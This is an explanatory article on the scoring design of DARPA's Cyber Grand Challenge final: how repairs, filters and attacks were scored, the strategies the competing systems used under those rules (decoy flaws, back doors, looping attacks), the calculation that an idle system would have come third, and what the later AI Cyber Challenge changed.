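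A rule can search for a fixed string or a regular expression (a pattern of characters), skip bytes, or replace a string with another of the same length. It can also set and check named markers, so one rule applies only after another has matched. cb-proxy keeps a separate buffer for each side of the connection. It adds new data to the buffer and tries the rules in order. When a rule matches, cb-proxy removes the data that rule inspected and tries the rules again, until none match.

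DARPA illustrated the difficulty with CADET_00001, a sample service that accepts 128 bytes into a buffer made for 64. The obvious filter blocks any client that sends more than 64 bytes. But the filter's buffer can hold data from several messages, so two harmless requests of 40 bytes each would add up to 80 and trigger the rule. DARPA's solution was to empty the client's buffer whenever the service answered. With shorter names, its two rules look like this:

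```
block (name:"too long"; side:client; regex:".{65}";)
admit (name:"reply"; side:server; regex:".*"; flush:client;)
```

To write such a filter, a system had to analyze both the flaw and the pattern of messages between client and service. DARPA capped each buffer at 100 KB, and buffering added processing time even below that limit.

All of a team's services shared one filter device, so a bad filter for one service could lower the scores of all the others. In June 2016 a competitor reported that some of its rules had overloaded the device and slowed every service on its host, and asked for a separate virtual device for each challenge set. DARPA refused, saying that load and competition for resources were real constraints on network defenders and had always been part of capture-the-flag contests.

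### Measuring the delay

Delays caused by filters counted against availability, but DARPA's FAQ and the designers' article describe the measurement differently. In December 2015, DARPA said it would compare the execution time of a team's rules with that of an empty rule set and combine the increase with the service's execution time. According to Price and colleagues, the final instead used elapsed (wall-clock) time, measured at the machine that sent the polls, as a separate overhead.

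The FAQ entry most likely describes an earlier plan. Price and colleagues say that they tried counting processor cycles on the filter device, but the results varied too much between runs while the device ran Linux. They then moved the whole infrastructure to FreeBSD and tuned its kernel until wall-clock measurements became repeatable. DARPA left the old answer in the last version of the FAQ, dated the day before the final. Competitors could test filters beforehand against a practice opponent, but those who relied on the written description would have misunderstood how filters were measured.

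The difference mattered because wall-clock time at the polling machine covers everything between request and answer, including any wait for a busy processor on the defended host. A service could therefore lose points even if its filter and code were fast. Services that answered very quickly were the most vulnerable, since a tiny delay was a large percentage of their response time. Price and colleagues later advised other organisers to avoid the metric.

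### The score for one round

The final kept the product of three terms but changed all of them. The referee calculated a score for each service in each round and added up the results:

```
worst overhead = largest of: CPU time, memory, wall-clock time, 0.25 x file size

security       = 1 if at least one opponent's PoV worked against the service
                 2 if none did

evaluation     = 1 + x / (N - 1)

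round score    = availability x security x evaluation
```

Here x is the number of opponents on whose copies the system proved a flaw, and N is the number of systems. With seven finalists, each opponent counted in x added one sixth to the evaluation term. Price and colleagues also cut the overhead allowed without penalty from 10% to 5% (20% for file size) to bring it closer to what industry demands of security products. They took that standard from the rules of the BlueHat Prize, a Microsoft contest for new defences.

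Suppose a system proves a flaw on three of its six opponents, no opponent hits its own copy, and its availability is perfect. It scores 1 x 2 x 1.5 = 3, which the referee's interface showed as 300. The table sets this beside other outcomes for one service in one round:

| Outcome | Calculation | Shown as |
|---|---|---|
| Hits all six opponents, is not hit | 1 x 2 x 2 | 400 |
| Hits three, is not hit | 1 x 2 x 1.5 | 300 |
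| Hits three, is hit | 1 x 1 x 1.5 | 150 |
| Hits three while its own service is down for a repair | 0 x 2 x 1.5 | 0 |
| Does nothing, is not hit | 1 x 2 x 1 | 200 |
| Does nothing, is hit | 1 x 1 x 1 | 100 |

An attack raised the attacker's score and lowered the victim's. A system that hit three opponents could earn 3 points for a service instead of 2, and each victim lost half its score for that service, no matter how many opponents hit it that round. Downtime reduced a system's score for a service to zero, including any reward for attacks on the same service, so a system with a good attack had a reason to delay its own repair.

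### What doing nothing was worth

An untouched service earned nothing in qualifying, but in the final it earned 1 or 2 points per round as long as it ran properly. Over the 15 rounds of YAN01_00015, an idle system would have earned between 15 and 30 points. In a round when nobody attacked successfully, a perfect repair scored no higher than an untouched service, and the repair had already caused a round of downtime.

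The main reason is that DARPA no longer used reference PoVs, the proofs of vulnerability written by the challenge authors. Price and colleagues expected teams to keep changing their services in response to attacks, so that the reference PoVs would stop working after the first round. That is plausible for replaced binaries. A controlled crash depends on a program's exact layout, and a repair can shift that layout without removing the flaw. A failed reference PoV would then be little evidence of the repair's quality. But reference PoVs would have kept working against services that teams left unchanged. Without them, a known flaw did not lower a team's score until an opponent exploited it. Price and colleagues later acknowledged that keeping the reference PoVs might have given teams more reason to defend their services.

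## What the competitors did under these rules

ForAllSecure's Mayhem won the final, ahead of TECHx's Xandra and Shellphish's Mechanical Phish. Linux Today's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem* lists their prizes as $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. Shellphish says that Mechanical Phish made more successful attacks than any other system and had the fewest services exploited, but that it lost points on game strategy.

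### When a repair was worth the downtime

The round of downtime somewhat discouraged constant replacement. Price and colleagues interviewed the teams afterwards and found that some had postponed repairs and avoided replacing a service twice because of the downtime. They describe three policies without naming the teams.

Team A generally replaced a service only after signs that an opponent had compromised it. It never replaced that service again, even when feedback showed that the replacement had zero availability. This was probably a bug, because the team had made a last-minute decision to remove the code that reacted to poor availability.

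Team B replaced all but three of its services, apparently whether or not anyone had attacked them. If a replacement had poor availability, the system went back to the original program. It sometimes did so by mistake, when the replacement was perfect but an unrelated service was using so much processor time that the whole host slowed down.

Team C replaced half of its services, also regardless of attacks. When availability was poor, it usually uploaded another replacement, which caused more downtime.

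Whether early repair pays depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose that the service has full availability, that the repair works and costs no performance, and that the system earns nothing from its own attacks on that service. Suppose also that an opponent who finds a working attack repeats it every round, and that the news reaches the defender only after the first of those rounds:

```
repair early:   service down for one round        2 points lost

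wait, and an attack succeeds in round k:
  round k       attack succeeds                   1 point lost
  round k+1     attack succeeds, repair uploaded  1 point lost
  round k+2     service down                      2 points lost
                total                             4 points lost
```

A team that repairs a service early is certain to lose 2 points, while a team that waits loses 4 points if it is attacked. Early repair is therefore better on average only if the chance of an attack is above one half. An imperfect repair raises this threshold, since a 5% loss of availability takes away another tenth of a point in every round without an attack. A team that waits also loses fewer than 4 points if the organisers withdraw the service soon after the attack.

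In the final, competitors proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 challenge sets, or 24%. Under the assumptions above, a system that repaired all 82 early would have lost 164 points to downtime. A system that waited would have lost at most 80, even if opponents had used all 20 flaws against it. The scoreboard multiplied points by 100, so the difference would have been 8,400, slightly more than the gap between Mayhem and Xandra.

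Price and colleagues call early replacement suboptimal for this reason, but the teams could not have known the figure in advance. In qualifying, competitors had found flaws in about three quarters of the programs, and at that rate early repair would have been worthwhile. Unrepaired programs had also scored zero in that round, so teams had built their systems to repair everything. The final had fewer teams and required much stronger proofs.

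The round-by-round scores show how much downtime reduced a system's score. fuzyll (2016), a security researcher whose employer had been involved in the contest, extracted them from DARPA's data. Round 2 was the first in which repairs could take services down. Mechanical Phish scored 850 in that round and Xandra scored 1,700, while a system that did nothing would have scored 2,600.

A well-chosen replacement could still raise a team's score quickly. Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round* lists four services that Shellphish replaced in round 86 and two that CodeJitsu replaced. Shellphish's score fell from 2,900 in round 85 to 2,333 in round 86. CodeJitsu's fell only from 2,509 to 2,433, then rose by exactly 400 in round 87, as it would if two services went from zero to full marks. Those two services had probably been scoring poorly before CodeJitsu replaced them.

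### How padding paid for general defences

Brumley (2018), of ForAllSecure, notes that a system also had to consider leaving a flaw in place if the patch would slow the program or break one of its functions. The organisers also intended the performance penalties to influence the kind of patch systems used. They wanted systems to fix the specific flaw, and they did not think that applying known general defences everywhere would advance the field. One such defence is control-flow integrity, which adds checks that a program jumps only to places its original code allows. Checks throughout a program use more time and memory than a fix in one place, so penalising the use of time and memory should favour the specific fix.

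The organisers also padded the challenge binaries so that modest repairs would not add a large relative overhead to such small programs. Their build process embedded a PDF document in each program, along with code that computed its checksum (a short number calculated from the data, normally used to detect changes). The service would have worked correctly without either.

During testing before the final, teams could discover that they were free to remove both the checksum and the PDF. Suppose the baseline program uses 100 units of processor time, 20 of them for the checksum. A repaired program that omits the checksum can use those 20 units for general checks and still show no overhead. Removing the PDF freed memory in the same way.

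Many replacement binaries in the final used considerably fewer resources than the programs they were compared with. Teams could therefore deploy general defences, like those that had hurt Trail of Bits so badly in qualifying, with little or no availability penalty. Price and colleagues concluded that availability penalties alone cannot enforce specific repairs on small programs. The penalty applied to a program's total consumption, and the padding gave every team an allowance to use as it liked.

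### Why few teams used filters

The organisers expected teams to move work from their services to the network filter, where it would not count as processor time. They measured the filter's delay to prevent this. But most teams avoided filters entirely. Some told the organisers that they could not confidently estimate how much a filter would reduce performance and feared a heavy penalty.

The few filters that teams fielded were very simple. To stop memory disclosure attacks, they ended any connection whose data resembled a reference to the secret memory page. *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017), a message on a security mailing list, describes a filter that stopped an attack by blocking the first several bytes of the page's address, and calls the method fairly naive but effective.

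A system could use such a filter without understanding the flaw, so filters could be an easy way to defend services it could not repair. But installing one took the service down for a round, and the later penalty was unknown. Doing without filters was therefore sensible for a team that expected few successful attacks.

### Attacks that cost nothing

A failed attack carried no penalty, so a few teams sent generic proofs of vulnerability whenever they had no working attack on a service. One team's system guessed the contents of the secret page, and one guess was correct.

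The successful guess was luck. With about 15 services in play and ten attempts per round at each opponent's copy, a system could make roughly 85,000 guesses over the final. Each guess had about a one-in-a-million chance of working, so the chance of even one success was 8%. A hit on one opponent was worth about a third of a point for one round. At least twice, the same team's system also replaced a working attack with a guess and then failed to score in later rounds, so guessing may well have lost the team more points than it gained.

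Price and colleagues point out that failed attacks could still help the attacker by giving opponents more traffic to filter and analyse, and by making the real attacks harder to pick out.

Another team exploited the fact that the scoring measured elapsed time. After scoring, its proofs left the attacked service running in an endless loop, which used up processor time on the opponent's host. This slowed the other services on that host, which could then lose availability points. The limit of ten attempts did not prevent this, because the proofs did not need a flood of traffic. The victim had difficulty finding the cause because the loss appeared in services that nobody had attacked.

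Price and colleagues did not analyse whether the loops lowered anyone's score. They think the strategy had merit, because at least two teams significantly slowed their own services with flawed replacement binaries.

A successful attack carried a risk for the attacker, since the victim might learn from it how to attack others. Wiens (2017) confirms in *CGC Wrapup Video*, another mailing-list message, that replaying other teams' attacks "was absolutely a thing". A system with good monitoring could run the traffic it had received against a local copy of the service and detect which connections contained a working attack.

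### Decoys and back doors in published repairs

Price and colleagues found no evidence that any team exploited a flaw that an opponent's repair had accidentally introduced. Either the repairs introduced few new flaws, or the systems failed to find and exploit them in time.

Publication led teams to add flaws deliberately. One team put a decoy buffer overflow in most of its replacement binaries. The flaw was easy to find and looked easy to exploit, but the program behaved differently on the final's hardware than in common analysis environments, and an attacker could not reach the flaw on that hardware. Several opponents submitted attacks on it. Wiens identifies the system as Rubeus, built by the team DeepRed, and says that rivals tried to exploit the decoy on multiple occasions.

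The decoy was an effective defence because it led opponents to use their attempts on a useless attack instead of a real one. It required almost no resources, and it worked only because DARPA gave opponents the repaired binary to study.

According to the interviews, several teams also built back doors into their replacement binaries to trap rivals who copied them. A rival that deployed such a binary would have been open to an attack that only the original team could make. The organisers had anticipated this tactic. Nobody redeployed a binary with a back door during the final, so the back doors earned no points, and it is unclear whether they deterred anyone.

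### Would an idle system have come third?

After the event, Fuzyll publicly complained that the live broadcast had shown two contradictory versions of the scoring formula, and that DARPA's documents did not explain how to calculate its three terms. The second complaint was mistaken, because DARPA had published the final's formula and defined each term on 10 March 2014, and the formula was still in the FAQ on the eve of the event.

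DARPA withheld the final's curves for converting overhead and failed polls into an availability score, though it had released the curves for qualifying. When a competitor asked in 2015 for a similar document for the final, DARPA replied that more information would follow through the FAQ, but the curves never appeared there. DARPA instead gave teams access to a test version of the competition framework until shortly before the final. Competitors therefore knew the formula but had to infer an important part of it by experiment.

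Fuzyll's main finding concerned the results. For each round, fuzyll counted 100 points for every service on which any competitor had proved a flaw and 200 for every other service. The sum is what a system would have earned by leaving all its services untouched:

| System | Total score | Difference from idle |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | +11,542 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | +3,536 |
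| *Idle system* | *258,500* | |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | -4,048 |
| Rubeus (DeepRed) | 251,759 | -6,741 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | -10,966 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | -12,063 |
| Crspy (Disekt) | 236,248 | -22,252 |

An idle system would have come third and won $750,000. The theoretical maximum was 568,800, more than twice Mayhem's score.

Fuzyll cautions that the calculation relies on the organisers' scores for each round, which fuzyll had not fully audited. Fuzyll adds that it may also miss attacks that failed only because every real opponent had already repaired the flaw. Those attacks would have succeeded against an idle system and lowered its total.

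Mayhem's record is some evidence for the estimate. According to fuzyll, Mayhem, the winner, did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because it took too long to receive data. In fuzyll's table, Mayhem's score equals the idle system's score in every round from 71 to 94, and only Xandra earned more over those rounds.

The main reason is that successful attacks were rare. Fuzyll's totals imply that competitors proved a flaw in only 259 of 1,422 cases (18%), where a case is one service in one round. In the other cases, repairing the service could not improve a system's score. Active systems also lost points to downtime and to repairs that worked badly.

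Fuzyll blamed the problem on the scoring's omission of known flaws, but still considered the game design "solid" and thought the result showed how hard the task was and how incomplete the systems were. This is only partly convincing. Systems lost little by staying idle, partly because attacks were weak, but also because the organisers dropped the authors' proofs, which would have halved an idle system's score on every service where one worked.

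### The designers' own lessons

Price and colleagues drew four lessons for people who organise such contests. The first is to look for weaknesses in the scoring rule before competitors do, by imagining teams that do nothing, only defend, only attack, or mix these strategies, perhaps at random. They had done this themselves, and added the penalty for downtime as a result. Their published example for the final includes an idle team, which scores 2 points when nobody attacks it, but the example does not show how often an idle team would escape attack. With an estimate of how many flaws the systems could prove, they could have judged how attractive it was to stay idle.

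They also advise organisers to make measurements reproducible, so that rerunning a round with the same inputs gives the same scores. They had to control the random numbers and limit the effects of process scheduling and the network. Where a measurement still varied too much, they had to adjust the formula to limit its effect.

The third lesson is to state exactly what is being measured. Price and colleagues had followed the maxim "you get what you measure", but it works only if competitors know what is being measured. They had withheld details partly to prevent gaming, but teams could still find the removable padding by experiment.

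Their last lesson is to avoid using elapsed time as a metric. It complicated the organisers' testing, discouraged the use of filters and probably prompted the looping attacks.

### What the AI Cyber Challenge kept

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025), a contest for systems that use large language models, replaced DECREE with real C and Java projects, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). Teams no longer attacked each other, though *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) suggests attacks on rivals' repairs as a format for future contests.

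DARPA kept testing repairs against all teams' proofs and brought back the challenge authors' proofs. A repair had to stop every known proof of a flaw and pass functional tests, though such tests still miss errors. Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents repair the contest's flaws. Among the repairs that passed every automatic check, reviewers found faults in 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's.

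The penalties changed most. DARPA no longer scored a repair's effect on performance, and an idle system earned nothing. The value of a proof or repair fell by up to half as the deadline approached. Inaccurate submissions reduced the score for the whole challenge, including failed proofs, which had previously carried no penalty. The company Theori lost 16.3 points to this accuracy penalty and, as a result, lost second place to Trail of Bits.
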